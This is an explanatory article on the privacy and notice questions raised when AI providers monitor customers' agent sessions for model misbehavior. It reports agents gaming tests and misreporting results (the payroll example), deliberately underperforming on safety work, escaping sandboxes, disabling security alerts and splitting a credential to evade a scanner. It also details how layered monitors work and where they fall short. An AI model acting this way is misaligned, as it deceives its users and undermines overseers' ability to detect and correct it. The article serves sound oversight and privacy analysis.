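# Must users be told when their AI agent sessions are monitored for the model's own misbehavior?

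## What is monitoring for model misbehavior, and how does it differ from watching for user misuse?

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, monitor both how people use the models and how the models behave. Misuse monitoring looks for users who break the law or the company's rules, for example by asking a model to write malicious software. Misbehavior monitoring looks for signs that the model itself is acting against the intentions of its user or developer, such as by deceiving the user, cheating on a task, or doing something nobody authorized. Providers used misbehavior monitoring mostly on their own work until 2026, when they began applying it to their customers' work. Both kinds of monitoring involve scanning what users type and the contents of their files. This raises the legal question of whether telling users about misuse monitoring is enough, or whether a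 company must also tell them about misbehavior monitoring.

### An accountant, an agent and a payroll program

Suppose an accountant asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program that gets overtime wrong. The company has a test that runs the program on known data and compares the result with the right answer. The agent opens the program, the test and the salary file, and tries several repairs, but none work. It then replaces the right answer stored in the test with the program's wrong answer. The test passes, and the agent reports that payroll works.

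This run is an agent session, meaning one run of an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by editing files or sending messages. The record of the session, called its transcript, contains the user's messages, the files the agent read, its tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning (the text in which it works through a problem before acting, also called its chain of thought). Here, the transcript contains the accountant's request, the program, both versions of the test, the agent's reasoning and closing report, and the salaries of 200 people.

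Altering the test is reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing the task. The "reward" is the score a model earns for its results in training, which it can learn to get by a shortcut. The payroll case is invented, but the behavior is well documented. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) lists subverting tests in coding tasks among the behaviors that OpenAI's researchers caught by reading models' reasoning.

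Misalignment covers more than cheating on tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight, and a misaligned model falls short of that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Staff told an agent to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a hole in its sealed-off environment so that it could publish the results.

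Sabotage is narrower and means that a model deliberately undermines the work or the oversight it is part of. For example, an agent commits sabotage if it builds an alarm for unauthorized file access and purposely leaves out its own account. In practice, it is hard to show that a model acted deliberately. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who saw the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and report nonexistent obstacles while working on safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the researchers framed the work as safety research and about 16 percent when they framed it as capabilities research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of strategy and thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and did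 not want to refuse openly. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

A flag is a monitor's mark that a session deserves a closer look, not proof that anything went wrong. Flags can far outnumber actual problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, from red-team work, evaluations, training environments and other sources, for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found no incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

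### Two monitors, one text

A misuse monitor scans the payroll transcript for fraud by the accountant, such as wages for people who do not exist or a request to hide a payment. A misbehavior monitor scans it for cheating by the agent, but the agent's actions alone don't show whether it cheated. If the accountant had written that the stored answer was out of date, the agent would have been following instructions when it edited the test. The monitor therefore has to compare the edit with what the accountant wrote, and perhaps with what the program computes from the salary file. As a result, monitoring for the model's misbehavior does little, by itself, to reduce how much information about people the monitor reads.

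What differs is the use made of the reading.

| | Misuse monitoring | Misbehavior monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is in question | The user's | The model's |
| What counts as a hit | Signs that the user is breaking the law or the provider's rules | Signs that the model deceived, cheated or exceeded its instructions |
| Who may be harmed | Mostly outsiders, such as victims of fraud or hacking | Often the user, but also anyone whose data or systems the agent can reach |
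| What follows a hit | Blocked outputs; limits on the account or loss of it | A paused or stopped session; a request to check the agent's work |

Providers make the same distinction. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes two ways a model skilled at hacking could lead to severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions with no malicious user present. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a heading for "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" and covers monitoring of the model separately, under "AI Control".

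The hits themselves look quite different on paper. For misuse, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen credentials. For misbehavior, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, describes a check on whether the agent is reading its instructions properly when it transfers or opens sensitive data or makes destructive changes. An accountant could go a whole career without doing anything on Anthropic's list. Opening sensitive data, on the other hand, is what payroll work consists of, and an ordinary, honest user may well set off a misbehavior monitor more often than a misuse monitor. (Neither company gives figures on this.)

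Harm is the least clear-cut of the four points. In the payroll case, the accountant relies on a false report and the employees get the wrong pay, so the harm falls on the user and people close to the user. If the GitHub submission harmed anyone, it harmed OpenAI by compromising its confidentiality. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's server on its own does the same damage as one following a criminal's instructions.

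The two kinds of monitoring differ more clearly in their consequences for the user. Anthropic's usage policy, which ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces, allows the company to throttle, suspend or terminate the access of a user who violates it, and to block or modify the model's outputs. These measures are sanctions, or close to it. When monitoring flags misbehavior by the model, the user is something like a witness or supervisor. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* invites the user to open the findings, compare them with what the user meant the agent to do, and in some cases let the session continue.

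Monitoring the agent can still cause problems for the user. OpenAI acknowledges that a pause can interrupt legitimate work. An organization can also arrange to receive the alerts centrally. If the accountant's employer does so, an alert about the agent may lead a manager to open a session in which the accountant also wrote something careless or private. The monitor may also be wrong about who misbehaved. A payroll file with false totals could be the work of a cheating agent or of a dishonest accountant who asked for them. OpenAI tells developers that a flag establishes neither that the user violated a policy nor that the agent went against its instructions.

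Companies also don't always keep the two categories apart. In one announcement, Anthropic describes the dangers of its most capable models as "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior", but the signals it lists mainly concern misuse, and it includes cyberattacks in which agents act destructively on their own among its examples of attempted misuse. It is hard to tell from the announcement whether Anthropic scans customers' sessions for an agent that rigs a payroll test.

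### Who is involved

Four parties have a stake in the payroll transcript. The provider is the company that runs the model. The customer is the organization that buys the service for its staff or its own users, here the accountant's employer. The end user is the person who instructs the agent, here the accountant. The 200 employees are third parties, whose information appears in the session though they take no part in it. Someone with a personal subscription is both customer and end user, but that person's session can still contain other people's emails or medical letters.

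European data-protection law also distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. While the agent repairs the payroll program, the employer looks like the controller, because it decided to use the salary file for that purpose, and the provider looks like its processor. The roles are less clear once the provider scans the transcript to learn how often its model cheats, because the employer may never have asked for that scan and may not know about it.

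Technical design can shift these roles somewhat. Under the scheme Anthropic announced for businesses, a customer can store the monitored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's detection software sends flags straight to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the session. The customer gains control over the records and human review (a person reading some or all of a flagged transcript), while Anthropic still operates the detection.

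### Notice of monitoring, notice of purpose, and consent

Discussions of monitoring often confuse notice that monitoring exists, notice of its purpose, and consent. A provider gives notice that monitoring exists when it tells people that someone, or some software, may examine their sessions, for example by writing "we may review conversations for safety." It gives notice of purpose when it tells them why. In the payroll case, it would say that it checks whether its agent followed the accountant's instructions. Consent is a person's free and informed agreement, which the person can refuse to give.

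A company can disclose monitoring without disclosing its purpose, and can disclose both without asking for consent. A shop that posts a sign about its cameras has given notice of monitoring. If the sign adds that the cameras are there to catch thieves, the shop has also given notice of a purpose, but it still hasn't asked customers to agree. If the shop then uses the footage to check whether its cashiers ring up the right prices, the sign is true but incomplete. The payroll accountant is in roughly the same position as that shop's customer when a provider's notice mentions only user misuse.

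Not being told this purpose may matter to the accountant for reasons besides privacy. An accountant who knows only about misuse monitoring may take a paused session for an accusation. Knowing that the provider also looks for cheating by the agent would give the accountant a reason to check the test. The 200 employees do not see the message on the accountant's screen, and the accountant cannot consent for them merely by clicking a button.

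### Why the question became pressing in 2026

OpenAI had monitored its models' behavior well before 2026, but it wrote in August of that year that it had focused on its internal use of the models and on its most advanced training runs. Some runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring. In July 2026, according to the report *OpenAI* by the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehavior monitors for those tests.

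Longer sessions were a second reason to monitor the model. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The agent then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI introduced a monitor that follows the whole session. This is sound engineering, but it means that more of a user's session is examined, including parts unrelated to the eventual problem.

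Companies soon extended this monitoring to customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had added misalignment monitoring, its name for misbehavior monitoring, to all outside use of the model with tools. The developer page describes narrower coverage, which excludes requests through one interface, Chat Completions. By October 1, Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* had reported that Google would monitor its new model's reasoning and actions during tasks and could stop a task that went beyond what the user intended. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put protections against misuse and misalignment under a single heading about outside use.

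An OpenAI engineer whose agent triggers an internal monitor works for the company that runs the monitor, but the accountant and the 200 people in the salary file do not. Unlike the internal version, the customer version does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, according to Diario TI. Software examines the session in both versions.

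## What does a misbehavior monitor read, and when does a person see the session?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) gives the fullest public description of a misbehavior monitor. It divides the company's internal system into four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The first layers use little computing power, so they can screen a lot of traffic. The later layers use more computing power and read more of each session, but they handle only the cases that earlier layers pass on.

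Suppose the payroll accountant works in OpenAI's own finance department. The accountant asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the overtime calculation, and the agent rewrites the test as before.

### From a probe to an investigation

Layer 0 checks a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it writes, rather than its text. Small classifiers called activation probes search those values for worrying patterns. SecurityWeek reported in August that they do this at every token (a word or piece of a word that the model produces). The activations depend on everything the model is working from, including the salary file, but a probe typically turns them into little more than a score. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts some false alarms in return.

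Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of unflagged traffic to Layer 1 for a closer reading, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The accountant's session would skip the probes, because internal Codex traffic goes straight to Layer 1. OpenAI's most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results, also go straight to Layer 1.

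Layer 1 is a language model that reads the transcript of the recent conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool use, and checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate a test. According to Diario TI, it works from the same context that the agent had when it acted. This greatly affects privacy, because the reviewing model can see whatever the agent could see. If the agent loaded 200 salaries to check the overtime, the reviewing model gets them too, along with anything the accountant wrote about a colleague while explaining the problem.

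OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from security monitoring, so it disabled the security alerts. A reviewer would need to read the user's words to know whether the user had asked for that, because a list of the agent's commands would show only that it had disabled the alerts.

For internal Codex sessions, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back to the user. It also runs whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI is moving toward running checks at least every 30 minutes.

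If the reviewer flags something, Layer 2 opens an investigation. An investigating agent can read the available transcripts from all of the first agent's context windows, including material the first agent could no longer see, and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment. In the payroll case, it might run the program on the known data to check whether the new "right answer" in the test is correct. That would be more reliable than only reading the transcripts, but it would also be another use of the salary file that the accountant didn't ask for.

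OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator at this layer. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it is supposed to work in). An alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying, even when it poses no immediate security risk. An agent that rigs a payroll test would probably fall more to the alignment investigator, since there was no break-in.

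Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other technical data from the systems involved and information from earlier incidents. The accountant typed none of this additional data and may not know it exists. If the agent reported that it worked only on local files, a network log could show whether it also contacted an outside server. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning.

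Internally, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors most workloads of the models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, and all internal Codex traffic, regardless of the model.

### When OpenAI's staff see a session

In the internal system, a software security investigator weighs the evidence and decides whether to alert a human responder. The alert comes from Layer 3, or directly from Layer 2 for workloads that skip Layer 3. Where OpenAI has turned on paging, high-priority alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders then review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the problem. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically in the meantime.

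In September 2026, a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

But this was a frontier training run, the only kind of workload whose alerts can page someone at night. According to Diario TI, OpenAI gets too many false alarms to page people around the clock for everything. Other traffic pages people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. Software would therefore read every turn of the finance department accountant's session closely, but no one would be paged right away if it flagged something. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

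People may also look at internal sessions for research. Alignment reviewers compare reports across many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. OpenAI uses the findings to study how models interpret instructions and where safeguards need work. It also publishes some cases, including that of the agent that disabled the security alerts, so that outsiders can examine the evidence.

In March 2026, IT Brief reported on an earlier and simpler stage of this monitoring, in which OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams for review. Many of these conversations came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behavior to test the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity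 level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by a model. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own.

Those figures work out to fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day across the company, which is few enough for a team to read every flagged transcript. Software was almost certain to read any given session an OpenAI employee ran, but a colleague was very unlikely to see it because of an alert.

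### What changes for customers

For ordinary companies that buy OpenAI's service, the customer version covers sessions with tools on models that pass the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. In practice, according to OpenAI's help page, the system applies to Astra models in ChatGPT, in Codex and through the API (the interface customers' own software uses to send requests to a model). It does not cover the accountant if their employer uses a less capable model.

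The customer version reads much the same core material as the internal one. OpenAI tells developers that it reviews the model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the customer version as parallel to the internal setup. NDTV Profit names only internal workloads for Layer 3, and OpenAI would often lack customers' logs anyway, since an agent may be running on the customer's own computers. Neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI specifies whether the probes, the random 5 percent sample and the investigating agent apply to customers' sessions. OpenAI has adapted the system to technical limits and privacy requirements, so some internal layers may not apply to customers.

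What the monitor can do about a problem depends on how the customer reaches the model:

| Route to the model | Does the monitor review the session? | Can it stop the session? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, with an Astra model | Yes | Yes, and in some cases the user can let it continue |
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes, with no general way to resume |
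| Responses API with none of these | Yes, according to the developer page | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No, though other safety checks apply |

OpenAI can recognize that a new request continues an old conversation, and so can refuse it, if the session uses persisted reasoning (which carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next), a WebSocket (a connection that stays open), or compaction (which summarizes earlier work). Without any of these, OpenAI can still review what the agent did, but it can't reliably identify the next step and block it.

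The help page describes monitoring of API requests only where a customer uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction. A developer who read only that page could conclude that OpenAI's monitor does not cover other API requests, but the developer page contradicts this.

The review is asynchronous: it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance. By the time the monitor stops the payroll session, the agent may already have saved the altered test, and stopping the session won't restore the old answer. An application using the API receives an error with a misalignment code, and OpenAI tells developers to halt the affected work and have a responsible person compare the agent's actions with the intended task.

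Under OpenAI's rule, customers' flagged sessions do not "routinely" go to its human reviewers. That wording allows exceptions, but NDTV Profit, which also reports the rule, does not describe any. If a person reads the accountant's flagged session, it is most likely the accountant or someone else at the same company.

Companies can make the second possibility more likely by setting up a webhook, which sends an automatic message to a server they run. They set it up separately for each API project. In ChatGPT and Codex workspaces, only the owner can set it up, not an ordinary administrator, and personal accounts can't use it. The message for an API project contains an alert's ID number and nothing about the session. With the right permission, the company can then retrieve a category of concern, whether OpenAI registered a block, and the ID numbers of the request and response involved.

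So the alert does not give the employer a transcript. If the company has kept its own records of agent sessions, its security team can use the alert to look up the request and read what the accountant wrote. Otherwise, the team has little more than a category. OpenAI advises developers to preserve the relevant tool calls and records under their own data policies, and warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

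Some business customers have a contract setting called zero data retention, or ZDR, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI still monitors these sessions, though honoring ZDR can limit the context available to the monitor. According to OpenAI's developer page, the stated reason in an alert for a ZDR request may be blank. According to its help page, a ZDR user whose chat has ended gets no detailed explanation and cannot resume the chat. The customers with the strictest privacy terms therefore learn the least about what the monitor found.

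OpenAI also reuses finished sessions to compare its models. It takes de-identified conversations from real use and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a second language model imitates the tools, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls and responses. This helps researchers see how a new model would have behaved in realistic work, but it requires keeping more than the chat. OpenAI says it does this in accordance with its privacy policies.

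### Reviewing transcripts afterward at Anthropic, and a live monitor at Google

Anthropic's system, as its August 2026 risk report describes it, reads sessions later than OpenAI's does. The report covers the situation up to July 15. According to a comparison of the companies by Diario TI (2026), an automated system reviews transcripts of Anthropic's internal use after the fact, using weaker models than the ones they check. For part of the traffic, it reviews only a 0.2 percent sample.

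An earlier risk report from Anthropic covered automatic offline monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed code changes. An offline monitor works from stored records and does not follow the agent live. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

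Sampling protects privacy, but delayed review weakens it because records have to be stored until someone reads them. A 0.2 percent sample leaves nearly all of the traffic it is drawn from unread. METR, an organization that tests AI models and their safeguards, found in October that human review at Anthropic came days late. Anthropic took much longer to discover a false report that a model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18, during the company's evaluations and internal use. It discovered the report on September 28, and if it did so by going back through transcripts, it had kept them for more than ten weeks.

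A separate Anthropic monitor checks training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor. OpenAI follows a similar rule, leaving a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. Both companies are trying to avoid teaching a model to hide its misbehavior. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged samples in training instead of discarding them.

Google has published less about its practice. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported in June that an internal prototype had reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, also asynchronously. The prototype became the basis for a live monitor of Google's Gemini Spark agent. DeepMind treats agents as possible insider threats, as a security team might treat employees with access to valuable systems. It proposes to judge monitoring by how much it covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly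 it responds. John "Four" Flynn, the laboratory's vice president of security, has said that part of the plan is in operation, but the company has not specified which part, so it is hard to say how much of a Gemini Spark user's session the monitor reads or whether anyone at Google sees the result.

### Why most flagged agents may have done nothing wrong

Serious misbehavior is rare, which affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In an illustrative example with invented figures, a provider monitors 1,000,000 sessions, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. The monitor detects 90 percent of those cases, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the sessions in which the agent behaved properly.

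| | Agent misbehaved | Agent did nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

This monitor correctly clears about 99.9 percent of honest sessions, yet only 90 of its 1,090 flags are correct, about one in twelve. Most of the people whose sessions it escalates had an agent that did nothing wrong. Honest sessions outnumber the others by almost 10,000 to one, so even a very small error rate among them produces more flags than there are real cases.

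The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.01 percent, there would be about 100 false flags and the same 90 true ones, so nearly half of all flags would be correct. OpenAI's March figures suggest that a rate this low is possible for more serious alerts, because moderate alerts, true and false together, came to less than 0.01 percent of sessions. But these were internal coding sessions, and the count excludes any alerts of lower severity. OpenAI's October account doesn't give numerical detection rates either, though the company found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models.

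When models misbehave less often, a monitor's flags are less likely to be correct. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. Suppose the number of misbehaving agents in the example also fell by half, to 50. The monitor would then produce 45 true flags and still about 1,000 false ones, so only one flag in 23 would be correct.

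Extra layers of automated review can reduce how often a person sees an honest session. If a second layer cleared 95 percent of the false flags and kept all the true ones, a human reader would receive 140 sessions instead of 1,090, and most of them would involve real misbehavior. But software would first have to read all 1,090 again, including the honest ones, probably in more depth.

Random sampling adds far more reading than the flags do. If the million sessions went through a first layer like OpenAI's, with 5 percent of the unflagged traffic moving up, about 50,000 unflagged sessions would get a fuller automated reading, nearly 50 times the number of flagged sessions. This sampling is justified because a provider that never looks at unflagged sessions can't find out what its probes miss. But a notice that mentioned only "suspicious" sessions would be wrong about most of the sessions that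 reached the second layer.

The table's sharp line between misbehavior and innocence is also a simplification. Google DeepMind reports that most of the events its monitor flagged came from the agent's misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. An agent that deletes a folder because it misread an instruction has no bad purpose, but its user would want to know. Some flags that are false as evidence of scheming are therefore still useful to the user, while others only interrupt work. OpenAI described its first whole-session safeguards, built for internal use, as deliberately conservative, and it has kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

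False alarms probably most affect people whose agents handle sensitive data every day, such as payroll accountants. If the false-alarm rate for payroll sessions were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, an accountant who ran ten sessions a day would have one falsely flagged about every two weeks. Each false alarm could lead someone to review a session containing other people's salaries.

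## Can a provider study model behavior without exposing individual users?

A flag exposes a user only if someone can trace it to the user's session. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to prevent this while still learning from the traffic. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, analyzes conversations in bulk and shows analysts only the patterns. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, both announced in 2026, examine individual customers' traffic but leave the contents in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys.

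### Clio and the study of conversations in bulk

Anthropic built Clio mainly to learn what people use Claude for, but researchers could ask it about the model's conduct in the same way. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which Claude does the reading that a human analyst would otherwise do:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. For the payroll session, the answer might be "fix an overtime calculation in business software."
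2. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters. It starts with a number of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Claude reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
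5. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts browse on a map.

Claude has instructions to leave out private information when it answers the question about each conversation and when it summarizes a cluster. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it would exclude a cluster made up of one accountant's fifty payroll sessions. Claude then reads the summaries and removes any cluster that contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that would identify a 15-person business.

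To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. To test privacy, they audited a run on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations and found no clusters with private data. This is good evidence against frequent leaks, but it can't rule out rare ones, and Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations for the same paper. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) says that the safeguards might miss some kinds of private information.

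Clio is also cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each, so cost would hardly stop a provider from using it to study nearly all of its traffic.

But Clio almost certainly wouldn't single out the accountant's session, in which the agent altered a payroll test. The published research left out business customers, but suppose Anthropic included them and used Clio to check whether the agent in each session had altered a test to make it pass. If the accountant's was the only such session, Clio would drop it for being alone. If agents had done the same in 100 of a million sessions, on enough different accounts, those sessions could form a cluster, and Anthropic would learn that Claude rigs tests and roughly how often. It still couldn't tell the accountant that payroll is wrong. If Clio instead grouped sessions by task, the rigged tests would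 be scattered among payroll software, games and websites, and might not show up at all.

### A mathematical guarantee, and what it rules out

Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because Clio produces free text, which is hard to fit to formal definitions of privacy. Liu and colleagues at Google took on that problem in *Urania* (2025), which applies differential privacy to the same task. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs *S*,

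P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The designer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Adding or removing one conversation can barely change the chance of any particular result, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from the result. Urania adds random noise when it forms clusters and picks out their common keywords. A language model then writes each summary from the keywords, without seeing the conversations. In the researchers' privacy test, Urania protected conversations better than a pipeline modeled on Clio that lacked the guarantee.

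The same guarantee prevents the system from helping the accountant. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely warning of a rigged payroll test, a single real case could raise the chance of a warning to at most 2.7 in 1,000. A system that reliably detected the accountant's session would not be differentially private.

Counting still works well. With the same ε, and each session counted once, the standard method would report a true count of 100 rigged tests to within 3 about 95 percent of the time. A provider could therefore publish how often its agents cheat, and track whether a new model cheats more, without revealing whose agents did it. (Protecting a user who ran many of those sessions would take more noise.)

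Anthropic's safety staff can use Clio to identify individual accounts for review. They start by looking for clusters that suggest violations of the company's rules, such as one about writing misleading fundraising emails. In September 2024, this led them to a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic found broad agreement between Clio and its existing safety classifiers about which clusters were concerning, with a correlation of 0.71. At the time, it did not let Clio's results trigger penalties automatically.

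Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that the company runs a different version of Clio for safety, whose results can be linked to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorized staff can see those results. The safety runs also cover some API traffic, though Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. The statement "we analyze usage with Clio" therefore leaves unclear whether the results can be linked to individual users.

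### Private Safety Processing

Under zero data retention, OpenAI's software checked each request separately and could not compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI says it needs some context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), just as it did when it began monitoring whole sessions.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which automated tools examine related requests together. The content of each request stays in the customer's own storage or goes into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the tools find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the content even after a flag. A customer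 that wants to appeal can look up the incident in its own records and choose what to share.

This design can in principle work from a single bad session rather than many similar ones. OpenAI mentions agents as well as attackers, such as a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The cheating in the payroll test would be harder to catch, because the agent had permission to edit files and each request could look like ordinary repair work. The software would have to compare the edit with the accountant's instructions, and OpenAI would need an alert category for this kind of cheating. Its preview doesn't describe one.

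The Russian technology site iXBT reported that the rollout began in September. By November 6, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so an accountant who fixes the payroll program through a personal subscription does not get this protection.

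The documentation also describes two arrangements that protect less. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, with written notice:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. People don't review it unless the law requires them to, but OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.
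- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. Two employees at different companies could therefore use the same model under contracts that both began with zero retention, yet have very different chances of a stranger reading their sessions.

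### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In June, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, and many regulated businesses objected. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can keep it in their own cloud accounts.

When someone at the company uses Claude, the system moves the prompts and responses into that account and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg) that the cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software to scan the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. When a scan flags transcripts, Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the software creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' ID numbers. The customer's security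 team then opens those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only the flags sent to customers, but Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the related data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data stays within that company's environment. The cloud provider's staff can't review the conversations either.

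The system went into public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it privately. It does not yet support Microsoft's platform.

Anthropic intends the system to catch both people who misuse agents and agents that exceed their users' intentions. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent exploiting software vulnerabilities to get into internal databases. One such break-in could produce a Safety Case, but quietly changing a number in a test file doesn't involve a break-in. The payroll session would stay in the employer's storage for 30 days, and the software might scan it and find nothing it was looking for.

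If it did produce a flag, someone at the accountant's company would have to handle it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer must now staff the queue of alerts. For the 200 people in the salary file, a cleared colleague is probably a better reader than a stranger at Anthropic, but the accountant may be less comfortable with a colleague reading the messages.

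| | Clio, for research | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content? | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer |
| What can the provider's staff see? | Summaries of clusters | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and metadata |
| Can it catch one altered payroll test? | No | Possibly, if a category covers it | Possibly, but the published examples are mostly attacks |
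| How far has it rolled out? | In use since 2024 | Rollout began in September 2026 | Public beta since November 2026 |

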